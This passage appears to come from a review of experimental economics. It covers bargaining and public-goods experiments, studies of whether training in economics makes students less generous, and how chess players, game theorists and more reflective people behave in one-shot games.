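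The games between trained and untrained people are more relevant because the money went to a person, so trained players had a chance to act selfishly at someone's expense. But a selfish trained player might also offer about $1.68. If everyone accepts that amount, the player keeps $3.32. If the player offers $1.25 instead, they keep $3.75 if the partner accepts and perhaps get $1.25 in the next round if the partner refuses. The larger offer therefore earns more on average if more than about 17% of untrained partners would refuse $1.25. A fair-minded player might offer the same amount out of consideration, so we can't infer the players' motives from the average offer of $1.68.

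Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, separated learning from social motives more completely. They taught one group the relevant parts of game theory and paid its members only for identifying their equilibrium choices in 18 games, whatever other participants did. This is a good way to test whether people can learn the theory, but the payments gave participants no reason to be kind or to predict anyone's behaviour.

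Researchers could test whether a lesson makes people more selfish by randomly assigning half the participants to receive it and then having everyone play a dictator game with a real recipient. Recipients can't refuse what they are given, and dictators have almost nothing to calculate, so a difference in giving would suggest that the lesson had changed the dictators' goals or their idea of what the experimenter wanted. A brief lesson might still have different effects from a semester-long economics course, which teaches techniques but also exposes students to new classmates and ideas.

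### The dispute over experienced bargainers

Experimenters began arguing in the 1980s about whether people stop being fair once they understand a game. In 1985, the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton ran a two-round bargaining game with 100 pence to divide in the first round and 25 in the second, so the equilibrium offer was about 25 pence. The most common offer in the first game was an equal split. Participants who had been player 2 then played a second game as player 1, and their offers clustered around 25 pence. Binmore and his colleagues suggested that people start with an equal split because it is familiar, then use their strategic advantage once they understand the game.

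However, the researchers told participants in the written instructions that they would be doing the researchers a favour by simply maximising their own winnings. Participants who would normally share might have taken this as a request to stop. The instructions could therefore have changed participants' goals, although the researchers meant to study their reasoning. Participants read the request before the first game, so it doesn't by itself explain why offers fell between the two games. But those who wanted to oblige the researchers may have learned how to do so by playing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues, by contrast, avoided suggesting any principle or decision in their instructions to ordinary participants, and required them to pass a test of understanding before they played.

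Three groups of economists soon challenged the result. Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz noted that an equilibrium offer of a quarter is fairly moderate. They tried games in which the second sum was either 10% or 90% of the first, so the equilibrium offer was also about 10% or 90%. Participants played twice, in different roles, and offers stayed far from these extremes. Experience as player 2 was evidently not enough to make people accept very unequal divisions.

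Janet Neelin, Hugo Sonnenschein and Matthew Spiegel used games of two, three and five rounds, each with $5 to start and an equilibrium offer of about $1.25. Offers in all three games would have been near $1.25 if players had learned backward induction, or near $2.50 if they simply wanted equal shares.

| Rounds | Sum in each round | Typical first offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5, $1.25 | About $1.25 |
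| 3 | $5, $2.50, $1.25 | About $2.50 |
| 5 | $5, $1.70, $0.58, $0.20, $0.07 | About $1.70 |

The offers followed the second sum in each game, as one would expect from selfish players who look one round ahead. In the two-round game, looking one round ahead is enough to find the equilibrium, so the participants in the 1985 experiment could have reached 25 pence without being able to solve a longer game. In the three-round game, which had the same sums as the one Johnson and colleagues later used, the same short-sighted reasoning led to an equal split that an observer could easily mistake for fairness.

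Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth found evidence that difficulty with calculation was not the only reason players departed from the equilibrium. They let the money lose value at different rates for the two players and had participants play ten times with changing partners. The equilibrium still predicted offers poorly. About four in five players who refused an offer then proposed a division that would give them less money than they had turned down. In the $5 game, for example, a player might refuse $1.50 and then propose an equal split of the remaining $2.50, which would give them only $1.25. Some of these players may have acted in haste and only later realised what was left. But such proposals were so common that many players probably cared about how their share compared with the other person's.

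Binmore returned to the problem with four co-authors in *A Backward Induction Experiment* (2002). They broke backward induction into its component assumptions and tested two of them separately, as Crawford explains in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* (2001). Participants played four bargaining games of one or two rounds, 20 times each, with changing partners.

Proposers demanded less in the second round of a two-round game than in an equivalent one-round game, which contradicts one assumption, that people play the last round of a multi-round game just as they would play that round by itself. Players also responded less to changes in the expected value of a further round than to equal changes in a fixed payment. This contradicts the other assumption, that players treat a future round as equal in value to whatever they expect to earn from it. Under that assumption, if refusing an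 offer leads to a second round worth $2 on average, players should respond as they would if refusing simply paid $2.

The matched games had the same possible earnings, so the comparison allowed for people who care about both players' earnings. A fixed taste for equal earnings could explain a generous offer, but not why the same person is less generous when the same choice stands alone. The experiment found signs of social preferences, as earlier ones had. It also found that both people who care about fairness and selfish people fail to reason backwards from their goals.

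### Kindness and confusion in public-goods games

Confusion has a more predictable effect in public-goods games, where a selfish player's mistakes can only raise contributions. James Andreoni tried to measure this effect in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995). In one condition, he paid participants based on how their game earnings ranked within the group, instead of paying them the earnings themselves. In the four-person example from the first section, Dev, the free-rider, would have won the largest prize, and Ana, the most generous, the smallest. Contributing lowers a player's rank and, because the prizes are fixed, can't make the group richer, so Andreoni treated contributions in this condition as a sign of confusion.

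Seeing their ranks might itself make people more competitive, so another group saw their ranks but received the usual payments. Comparing this group with the one paid by rank gave an estimate of how much cooperation came from kindness. On average, about 75% of participants cooperated. About half of these cooperators were confused about the incentives, while the other half understood that free-riding paid better and contributed anyway.

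Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban used computers for a similar purpose in 2002. Some of their participants played in a group with three computers and knew that their choices would not affect what the computers contributed, so contributing could not help another person or encourage anyone to cooperate later. By comparing these contributions with those in ordinary groups, Houser and Kurzban also attributed about half of all contributions to confusion.

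The two studies differ over why contributions fall from round to round. Houser and Kurzban attribute the fall mainly to players becoming less confused. Andreoni thought it could also reflect frustrated kindness, in which people who try to cooperate give up when others don't respond. This is close to conditional cooperation.

In 2013, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West presented a stronger challenge to the idea that people contribute out of kindness. Participants contributed about as much without being told that their choices benefited anyone else, and making those benefits clearer lowered contributions. In 2016, together with Claire El Mouden, they found that people also matched the contributions of computer partners, which could not benefit. Many participants wrongly believed that the most profitable contribution depended on how much the others gave. Standard tests would have classified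 some of them as conditional cooperators, when they may only have been trying to earn more money.

One objection is that people bring habits from ordinary life into the laboratory. Someone used to matching other people's efforts may match a computer's without considering whether that makes sense. Such a person has misapplied a cooperative habit but may still care about others. Habit is a weaker explanation for the participants' mistaken beliefs about profit, which suggest that many of them misunderstood the incentives.

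Confusion is also unlikely to explain all apparent kindness, since people refuse low ultimatum offers and share money in the dictator game, where there is little to misunderstand. Even in public-goods games, confusion explains only about half of cooperation, according to estimates by Andreoni and by Houser and Kurzban.

If those estimates are right, better understanding could reduce cooperation considerably without making anyone more selfish. Suppose four players start with 20 tokens each and contribute an average of 10. With a multiplier of 1.6, they finish with an average of 26 tokens. If a lesson removes the half of contributions that came from confusion, the average contribution falls to 5 and average earnings fall to 23. Conditional cooperators who notice the drop may then contribute less too.

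## Economics students and expert players: selection or training

A degree in economics teaches, over several years, much of the reasoning that solves these games. But students choose their own degrees, so any difference between economics students and others may reflect selection rather than training. In most comparisons since 1981, economics students have given less and cooperated less than other students. Researchers who followed the same students over time have mostly found that the difference was there from the start.

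### Early comparisons with other students

In the public-goods experiments in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981), participants divided tokens between two accounts. In the basic version, a private account paid its owner one cent per token. A group account paid 2.2 cents per token, shared among 80 people, so each token returned less than 0.03 cents to its contributor. High-school students still put 42% of their tokens in the group account, while 32 first-semester graduate students in economics put in 20%.

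Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, compare the economists' 20% with an average of 49% for all other participants in the series. The high-school students' 42% is a better benchmark because they played the same game as the economists, though for half the money. The higher stakes probably don't explain the gap, since high-school students who played a second time for doubled stakes gave 47%. But the economists were also older and, Frank and colleagues suspect, mostly male, while half of the high-school students were female. Gerlach (2017), in *The games economists play*, reports that a later attempt to replicate the result failed.

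Marwell and Ames also asked what a fair contribution would be. More than a third of the economics students refused to answer or gave answers too complicated to classify. The economics students as a group were about half as likely as other participants to say that fairness concerned them. Marwell and Ames suggested that economics may attract people who are preoccupied with money, or that students may start to behave like the people in the theories they study. Only two of the 32 economics students could name the theory behind the experiment, so few of them could have been deliberately giving a textbook answer.

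Carter and Irons (1991), in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, tried to separate selection from training by comparing new and advanced students in an ultimatum game over $10. Economics students proposed to keep about 70 cents more than other students, and the lowest offer they would accept was about 70 cents lower. Carter and Irons concluded that "economists are born, not made", because first-year students already showed the gap, whereas training should make it wider among advanced students.

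Their method is open to doubt. Frank and colleagues point out that the proposers were chosen for scoring higher on a word game, so economics students may have felt that they had earned a larger share. James, Soroka and Benjafield (1999) report in *Are economists rational or just different?* that the participants in that study only imagined what they would offer and accept. When James and colleagues had 28 Canadian students play for real money, 12 of the 14 proposers offered an equal split, but the sample was too small to compare disciplines.

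Frank and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Students met in groups of three, talked, and then privately chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two. If both players in a pair cooperated, each earned $2, and if both defected, each earned $1. If only one defected, the defector earned $3 and the other player earned nothing. Economics students defected in 60% of their choices and other students in 39%. After controlling for sex, year of study and the conditions of the game, the difference was about 17 percentage points, smaller than the 24-point difference between men and women.

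The gap almost disappeared when students could promise each other that they would cooperate. Economics students then defected 29% of the time and others 26%, compared with 72% and 47% when they could not make promises. Nobody could enforce the promises or find out who had broken them, so a player who wanted only money would have ignored them. Many economics students evidently cared about keeping their word, or were willing to cooperate once they expected the other player to.

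But expectations don't seem to be the whole explanation. Frank and colleagues asked 31 students in an economics course what they would do if they knew for certain that their partner would cooperate. Eighteen (58%) said they would defect, compared with 34% of students from other subjects. Since the question removed uncertainty about the partner, this gap suggests a difference in goals, but the question was hypothetical and the group was small.

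Frank and colleagues' evidence for training is a comparison of students in different years. When promises were not allowed, 54% of younger non-economists defected, but only 40% of older ones did. Among economics students, the rates were closer, at 74% for younger students and 70% for older ones. Economics courses may have prevented students from becoming more cooperative as they grew older. But the younger and older students were different people, so the more cooperative economics students may also have changed subject or dropped out.

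### Honesty surveys and lost letters

Frank and colleagues surveyed the same Cornell University students at the start and end of a semester to measure how their answers changed. They asked whether a business owner who received ten computers but was billed for only nine would report the mistake, and whether someone who found an envelope containing $100 would return it. Students estimated what other people would do and what they would do themselves.

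Two of the classes were introductory microeconomics. One instructor specialised in industrial organisation and game theory and emphasised how the need to survive can work against cooperation. The other specialised in economic development in Maoist China and spent less time on such material. The control group was an astronomy class. Answers became less honest most often in the game theorist's class and least often in the astronomy class, with the other economics class in between.

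*The Moral Effects of Economic Teaching* (Etzioni, 2015) averages the two economics classes and compares them with astronomy students. About 38% of economics students became less likely to say they would report the billing error, compared with 23% of astronomy students. For returning the lost money, it was 27% compared with 10%. Etzioni regards the contrast between the two instructors as more convincing evidence of a training effect.

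Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, are less convinced by the evidence from Frank and colleagues, who reported no significance tests. They say that unpublished averages from the study show that the economics class with the more conventional instructor gave considerably more cooperative answers at the start than the other class. Part of the later change in that class may therefore be a return towards the average. Frank and colleagues, however, say that the two classes began with virtually the same answers.

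Yezer and colleagues repeated the survey in two economics classes, a biology class and a psychology class at George Washington University. Six of the eight changes in the economics classes were towards less cooperative answers. But only two of the eight were significant even at the 10% level, and those went in opposite directions.

Surveys of this kind also don't separate honesty from candour, because a student who has learned to discuss self-interest openly may admit to a selfish inclination that others hide. The same problem affects a postal survey in which 9% of economics professors reported giving nothing to charity, compared with 1% to 4% of professors in other fields. Yezer and colleagues therefore wanted to observe what people did when they didn't know they were being studied.

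Researchers left stamped, addressed envelopes in 64 classrooms shortly before advanced classes began. Half the classes were in economics and half in other subjects, mainly psychology, political science and history. Each envelope contained ten $1 bills and a note about repaying a loan. Finders returned 18 of the 32 envelopes from economics classes (56%) and 10 of the 32 from other classes (31%). In two cases, economics students added notes about their efforts to find the addressee.

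The result contradicts the idea that economics students are more selfish in every situation, but it is based on 64 letters, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The cause of the difference is also unclear. For example, if advanced economics is harder than other subjects, it may attract more conscientious students.

The letters also suggest that people's descriptions of their own honesty are unreliable. Surveyed students put their chance of returning $100 at 68% on average, whether or not they studied economics. The actual return rate for letters containing $10 was closer to this in economics classes than in the others. This supports the suspicion that economics students give franker answers, although the survey covered introductory classes rather than advanced ones.

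### Real donations in Zurich

*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) provides a much larger test, using real donation decisions at the University of Zurich. Every semester, students renewing their registration had to decide whether to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund that made cheap loans to needy students, 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, both or neither. Across 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters, economics and business students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students.

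New students made their first decision before attending any lectures, so university teaching can't have caused any gap at that stage. The percentages below come from Frey and Meier's summary of the raw data. Students chose between economics and business only after about two years, so the first row combines the two groups.

| Stage of study | Economics | Business | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
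| First decision, before any lectures | 68% (combined) | 68% (combined) | 73% |
| Main stage, after about two years | 66% | 54% | 70% |
| Doctoral study | 63% | 59% | 61% |

Students who had taken economics at school were also less likely to give, but Frey and Meier still found the initial gap among students who had not taken it. Future business students accounted for almost all of the gap. Among students whose early decisions were on record, 61% of those who later chose business had donated in the first two years, compared with 73% of those who later chose economics. The low figure for business students in the main stage therefore largely reflects which students chose business.

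To test for an effect of training, Frey and Meier compared each student with themselves at different times, using a fixed-effects model. This controls for everything about a person that stays the same, such as a generous temperament or a wealthy family. The model can only use students who switched between donating and not donating at least once, which left 7,129 people. Another semester of economics had no significant effect on their donations beyond that of another semester in any subject.

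The estimate's margin of error runs from an 8% fall to a 4% rise in the odds of donating for each semester of economics, so it doesn't rule out a small fall that would add up over a degree. The accumulated effect would be clearest among advanced students, but doctoral students in economics were about as generous as doctoral students in other subjects.

A refusal to donate may also have little to do with selfishness, since someone who cares about needy students may think a fund is badly run. In a survey of 2,321 Zurich students, those in economics and business were more critical of the funds and further to the right politically. After controlling for these attitudes and for income, they were more likely than other students to say that they donated.

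An American study of donations found signs of both selection and training. As Etzioni reports, Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose found in 2011 that economics majors gave less than others regardless of how many economics courses they had taken, which suggests selection. But students from other subjects who had taken economics gave less than those who had not, which suggests training. People who choose economics may already have adopted its outlook, so a course would change them less.

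### One semester of microeconomics

Donating a few francs requires no strategy. Daniele Girardi, Sai Madhurika Mamunuru, Simon Halliday and Samuel Bowles instead had students play dictator and trust games for real money at the start and end of a semester. The students also guessed how others would play, earning money for accurate guesses, and answered questions about economic policy. *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024), a summary of the research, reports that 207 of the 295 students enrolled in five courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst completed both surveys. Four of the courses were in intermediate microeconomics, where undergraduates are most intensively exposed to the assumption of self-interest, and one was in nutrition.

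The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose economics students give $3.00 in the first dictator game and $2.70 in the second, while nutrition students give $3.50 and $3.30. The 50-cent gap at the start does not count as an effect of the course. Economics students reduced their giving by 30 cents and nutrition students by 20, so the estimated effect of economics is a reduction of 10 cents. An earlier presentation by Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, gives the equation:

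y = α + γ × Post + β × (Econ × Post) + u

Here y is a student's choice, and α is a constant for each student that captures lasting differences between students. Post is 1 in the second survey and 0 in the first, so γ is the change that all students share. Econ is 1 for students taking microeconomics, so β is the additional change among them. Everything else is in u. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had taken economics.

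Economics students began the semester slightly less generous than nutrition students and with a much more favourable opinion of markets. During the semester, the two groups changed by similar amounts. Girardi and colleagues found that studying economics had no discernible effect on self-interest or on beliefs about other people's self-interest, either in the conventional courses or in the one that used a newer curriculum, which they call post-Walrasian. The possible exception was that economics students became less opposed to strict limits on immigration.

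With only about 200 students, the study could have missed a modest effect. An earlier version of the analysis had 156 economics students and 46 nutrition students. If students' choices in the two surveys correlate at 0.5, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation in either direction, or roughly 70 cents out of $10 in a typical dictator game. The study therefore counts against a large effect of one semester, but not against an effect of 40 cents or a gradual change over a whole degree.

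Students also usually take an introductory course before intermediate microeconomics, so the gap at the start of the semester may reflect earlier teaching as well as selection. The Zurich data avoid this problem because new students chose before their first lecture.

A randomised experiment gives the opposite result for a much shorter lesson. Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) gave randomly chosen participants a brief lesson that included the standard assumptions of self-interest and strategic thinking. They then behaved more selfishly in the ultimatum game, the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. Random assignment rules out selection, and better calculation can't easily explain the drop in dictator-game giving.

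The lesson also reduced total earnings in the ultimatum game, so it must have led to more refusals. Some proposers had presumably learned to make low offers without learning how real people respond to them.

It is less clear that the lesson changed anyone's goals. Like the written instructions in the 1985 bargaining experiment, it may have led participants to think the experimenters wanted selfish choices. Girardi and colleagues think the effects of brief exposure might be temporary. That would reconcile the two results, since their second survey came at the end of a semester, not minutes after a lesson.

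### Lower expectations of other people

Training may change what students believe about others without changing how much they care about them. In *Economics Students*, Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021) looked for this pattern among 600 students from 19 degree programmes at the University of Granada. They measured compassion by asking students how much it worried them that some people had less money than they did, and envy by asking the same about people who had more. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, compassion corresponds to the dislike of being ahead (β) and envy to the dislike of being behind (α).

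First-year economics and business students already reported less compassion than other first-year students, and the gap was no larger in later years. The groups did not differ in envy. When asked whether they agreed that fewer people will be willing to work if unemployment benefits increase, first-year students in all subjects gave similar answers. In later years, economics and business students were much more likely than others to agree. Espín and colleagues conclude that economics attracts less compassionate people and then teaches them to expect more selfishness from others.

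The question about unemployment benefits is an imperfect measure of that expectation. Espín and colleagues note that the statement is a standard textbook claim, so some students may have been repeating what they had learned about labour markets. A person may also think that higher benefits discourage work without expecting strangers to be unfair in a bargaining game. The study compared different people in different years, with only about 60 first-year students in economics and business. Girardi and colleagues, who used real games and followed the same students over a semester, found no change in the students' beliefs about others.

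Gerlach measured expectations in a game with 165 students at a British university. A proposer divided £12 with a receiver, and a third player, the judge, could accept the division or pay £2 to replace it. Every student played all three roles, starting as a receiver who guessed what the proposer would offer.

| Average response | Economics | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer considered fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
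| Offer expected from others | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Offer made | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Judges who replaced an offer they considered unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

Economics students had nearly the same idea of a fair offer as everyone else and did not clearly differ in how often they mentioned fairness when explaining their choices. However, they expected lower offers from others and made lower offers themselves. Gerlach estimates that lower expectations account for about 53% of the difference in offers and concludes that economics students act selfishly partly because they don't expect others to follow the shared fairness rule.

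That estimate assumes that students formed their expectations before deciding what to offer. They stated their expectations before making an offer, but they had read all the instructions and may already have decided what to do. Someone who plans to offer £3 may guess that others will do the same. The judges' decisions are also ambiguous, since a judge who cares only about money never pays to correct an unfair offer, whatever the judge expects of others.

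Economics students were poor at predicting how people would behave in this game. The average offer, weighted by group size, was about £4.28, so economics students' guesses were £1.40 too low. The other students' guesses averaged about £4.09, only 19 pence too low. Marwell and Ames found a similar error decades earlier, when they asked experts on public goods, nearly all of them economists, how much ordinary participants would contribute. The experts predicted about 20% on average, roughly half of what people contributed in most of the experiments. More accurate predictions might therefore make some economics students more generous.

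### Chess players in the centipede game

Chess players practise looking ahead but aren't taught that people are selfish. Two groups of economists have tested them with the centipede game, in which the pot grows each time a player passes. In a standard version, the first player can take $4 and leave $1. If she passes, the second player can take $8 and leave $2, and if he passes, she can take $16 and leave $4. The amounts keep doubling over six moves. If both players always pass, the first gets $256 and the second $64.

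At the sixth move, the second player would rather take $128 than pass and get $64. The first player should therefore take $64 at the fifth move, since passing would leave her with $32. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, so she should take $4 immediately. Few people do so in ordinary experiments.

In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that when chess players played the centipede game at tournaments, 69% of games ended at the first move. Every grandmaster who moved first took the money. In a laboratory experiment, students stopped immediately in about 3% of games against each other and about 30% of games against opponents they knew were chess players.

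The students' behaviour changed although their ability to reason presumably did not. A first player who stops immediately gets $4. If she passes, she gets $2 if her opponent takes the money, but can take $16 if he passes too. A player who cares only about money should therefore pass if she thinks the opponent is at least one-in-seven likely to pass. A selfish expert may do best by passing once against an ordinary student, but would lose $2 by passing against someone who is sure to stop. The decision to stop immediately reflects what a player expects the opponent to do as much as how well the player reasons.

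Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff obtained a very different result with chess players at tournaments in the United States. In *Checkmate* (2011), they report that only about 4% stopped at the first move and that none of the grandmasters did. The players also played Race to 100, in which two people take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. If each can add from 1 to 10, a player who brings the total to 89 can force a win, because the opponent must then leave a total between 90 and 99, from which the player can reach 100. Working backwards gives further winning totals of 78, 67 and so on down to 1.

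Race to 100 is a zero-sum game, so players cannot gain by trusting each other, and it tests backward induction more directly than the centipede game does. Many of the chess players solved it, but those who did were no more likely than the others to stop early in the centipede game. Failure to look ahead evidently does not fully explain why players passed.

It is unclear why the two sets of chess players behaved so differently. They may have had different expectations of their fellow players, or differed in how much they cared about one another's earnings. Neither experiment separated these two factors well enough to show which explanation is right.

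### Game theorists in the traveler's dilemma

Game theorists know the standard solutions well, but they don't necessarily follow them. In Kaushik Basu's traveler's dilemma, an airline loses identical items belonging to two passengers, and each separately claims an amount from $2 to $100. If the claims match, the airline pays both in full. If they differ, it pays the lower claim plus $2 to the passenger who made it, and the lower claim minus $2 to the other.

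Two passengers who both claim $100 receive $100 each. But a passenger who expects the other to claim $100 can get $101 by claiming $99. If both reason this way, $98 becomes better than $99, and the same reasoning continues down to $2, the only equilibrium.

Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society to play the Traveler's Dilemma, and 51 took part. Of the 45 who chose a single amount, only three claimed $2, the equilibrium amount. Ten claimed $100, and 23 claimed between $95 and $99. A player who claims $2 can never earn more than $4 from a match, so the equilibrium claim did badly against this group. All of them could have worked out the equilibrium, but most apparently expected the others not to play it.

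A high claim can be selfish, because a player who expects claims in the high nineties should earn the most by claiming just below them. The ten who chose $100 are harder to explain as selfish, since claiming $99 never earns less and sometimes earns more. They may have wanted to benefit both players, or thought a dollar or two was too little to matter.

### Law students at Yale

Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits studied a different kind of expert group, students at Yale Law School, in *The distributional preferences of an elite* (2015). The students played a series of dictator games in which giving up $1 sometimes added more than $1 to the other person's earnings and sometimes less. This variation let the researchers estimate how much each student cared about their own earnings and whether they preferred equal shares or a larger total. The researchers also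 checked whether each student's choices were consistent with any stable set of goals.

The law students chose more consistently than a broad sample of Americans and gave less weight to the other person's earnings. About four in five put a larger total ahead of equality, compared with about half of the broader sample. The students who cared more about equality were more likely to go on to work for non-profit organisations, so the measure seems to reflect preferences that matter outside the laboratory.

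The comparison can't show that consistent reasoning makes people less fair. Yale admits students who have succeeded in a long series of competitions, and they probably differ from other Americans in wealth, age, ambition and expected earnings. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measure but not for those they don't. Comparisons with grandmasters and game theorists have the same problem, because these people have spent years in fields that most people never enter or soon leave.

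An earlier study by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits dealt with this problem by comparing Yale law students with one another. The school randomly assigns first-term students to instructors, some with a background in economics and others in the humanities. Students whose instructors had trained in economics later put more weight on the total payoff and less on equality. Selection can't explain that difference, though an instructor's politics or teaching style might. Preferring a larger total also differs from greed, since someone with that preference will give more when a gift is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver.

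## Cognitive ability, deliberation and giving in one-shot games

Economists, chess players and law students differ from other people in many ways besides skill. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing the reasoning of ordinary participants and checking whether high scorers treat strangers better. In one-shot games, where nobody can gain from a good reputation, high scorers are not consistently more generous or more selfish. They often give less than others when giving costs them money, and more when it costs them nothing. Hurrying people, or telling them to think first, seems to change their giving very little.

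### Three ways to measure reasoning

Each question in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test, is a grid of abstract shapes with one missing. The test-taker picks the shape that completes the pattern. The questions require little language or school knowledge.

The cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, measures whether people check their first thought. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The original test has two more questions of this kind, and later versions have seven in total.

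Some people score low on the Cognitive Reflection Test because they give the tempting wrong answer, and others because they make a different mistake in the arithmetic. In *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*, Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015) therefore classify people as impulsive only if they give the tempting wrong answer to at least two of the three questions, and as reflective if they answer at least two correctly. Among 96 students in Rome, 51% were impulsive and 42% reflective.

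Reflection and intelligence overlap but are not the same, since an intelligent person may still answer without checking. *The cognitive basis of social behavior* (Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.43 between tests of the two among 150 students at Chapman University in California.

Level-k estimates, which come from contests such as the guessing game in the first section, measure ability less purely because they also depend on how far players expect others to reason.

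### Gifts that cost money and gifts that are free

Early studies of the dictator game suggested that cleverer people keep more. In *Share and Share Alike?*, Ben-Ner, Kong and Putterman had participants divide $10 and take a short test of cognitive ability. Higher scorers gave less, but the relationship was clear only among women. Brandstätter and Güth (2002) found a correlation of −0.29 between test scores and giving. High scorers also expected other dictators to give less (a correlation of −0.34), so they may have differed from low scorers in what they thought was normal as well as in how much they cared about the recipient.

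Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2012), in *Too smart to be selfish?*, found a more complicated pattern among students at Rutgers University. They compared giving with students' grades and with their percentile ranks on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Among the 86 students with SAT scores on record, each additional point of grade average, on a four-point scale, was associated with keeping about $1.55 more out of $10, but each additional ten percentile points on the maths section with keeping about 56 cents less. Verbal scores had no clear relationship with giving.

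Chen and colleagues suggest that the signs differ because grades reflect motivation as well as ability. The same applies to scores on reasoning tests in experiments, which usually offer no reward for correct answers, whereas nearly everyone has a reason to try hard on the SAT. If so, ability itself may go with generosity, while people who work hard at an unpaid test may be less generous. The evidence is thin, however, because the relationship between grades and giving was weaker and not statistically significant across all 185 students with recorded grades.

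The same students made nine choices for much smaller amounts, where choosing the generous option every time would have cost at most 12 cents in total. Students with higher grades were more generous in these choices, although they had kept more in the $10 game. How much generosity costs may therefore matter more than which test researchers use.

Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara varied that price directly. Each of their dictators made 24 decisions, using a slider to choose a point between two extremes. In some decisions, giving the recipient more left the dictator with less. In others, only one person's payment changed, or both payments rose and fell together. The percentages below are shares of the largest amount available to the person named.

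| Decision | Reflective dictators | Impulsive dictators |
|---|---|---|
| Giving costs the dictator money: share given to recipient | 7.9% | 11.5% |
| Giving is free: share given to recipient | 74.2% | 64.0% |
| Both payments rise together: share taken by both | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Only the dictator's payment changes: share kept by dictator | 99.4% | 97.7% |

The reflective dictators gave about a third less than the impulsive ones when giving cost them money, but noticeably more when it was free. A very weak concern for other people could explain both results, because it would have almost no influence when a dictator's own money is at stake but would determine the choice when giving is free. An entirely selfish dictator would not care what the recipient received, so any free giving would be arbitrary.

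An earlier study by Millet and Dewitte fits this pattern. People who scored higher on Raven's matrices were more likely to favour allocations that gave another person more than they got themselves, without reducing their own share. The allocations were hypothetical, so generosity required even less sacrifice.

### Caring about totals or about equal shares

Corgnet and colleagues looked more closely at what less reflective people want. In their second study, 158 students in Madrid repeatedly chose between €10 each and an unequal alternative. The table compares students who scored below and above the median on the reflection test.

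| Alternative to €10 each | Less reflective students who chose it | More reflective students who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| €10 for the student, €18 for the other person | 48% | 68% |
| €11 for the student, €19 for the other person | 61% | 79% |
| €12 for the student, €4 for the other person | 55% | 60% |
| €8 for the student, €16 for the other person | 16% | 15% |

In the first row, a student who insists on €10 each leaves the other person €8 worse off and gains nothing. In the second row, an equal split costs the student €1 and the other person €9, yet 39% of the less reflective students chose it. If fairness means closeness to an equal split, the less reflective students were fairer. But many people would prefer a more reflective student as a partner, who is more likely to let them have the €19.

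Some people who refuse to let another person get ahead are spiteful, meaning that they like to be ahead, rather than egalitarian. In the first study, with the American students, one decision was whether to cut another person's payment from $2 to $1 without gaining anything. The estimated share who did so fell from about 24% among students who answered none of the seven reflection questions correctly to about 4% among those who answered all of them correctly. Corgnet and colleagues conclude that less reflective people include more egalitarians and also more spiteful people. An average generosity score would hide this difference, because the two groups partly cancel each other out.

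The American results also suggest that reflection matters more than general intelligence. Students with higher Raven scores were more willing to let the other person get ahead, but this relationship disappeared after controlling for reflection scores. Reflection scores still predicted these choices after controlling for Raven scores.

One interpretation is that reflective people care about efficiency, meaning the total amount everyone receives. *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares* supports this with experiments in the United States and India, in which people who scored higher on reflection or took longer to decide tended to choose larger totals. But in the last row of the table, reflective students were no more willing than others to give up €2 to raise the other person's payment by €6. They seem to be less concerned about being behind,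 rather than more willing to sacrifice for a larger total.

People who mind being behind less, which means a lower α in Fehr and Schmidt's model, should also be more willing to accept low ultimatum offers. Consistent with this, Dustin Calvillo and Jessica Burgeno found in 2015 that people with higher reflection scores accepted unfair offers more often. Wim De Neys and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2011. They compared the people who rejected unequal offers most and least often on a task in which participants must sometimes stop themselves from pressing a button. Those who rejected the fewest offers controlled their responses better.

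These correlations do not establish whether thinking reduces the desire to reject. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel tested this by making responders wait about ten minutes before answering. Responders accepted fewer than 20% of low offers without the delay and 60% to 80% after it. However, the wait may have allowed anger to fade without improving anyone's reasoning, since participants needed no further calculation to see that some money is more than none.

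However, evidence from brain stimulation suggests that refusing money may also require some self-control, at least for people who want to uphold a standard of fairness. In 2006, Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. Participants then accepted more unfair offers, although they still judged them unfair. Accepting a low offer doesn't prove that a responder is selfish, since an altruistic one may accept it to benefit the proposer.

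### Mistakes, wealth and student samples

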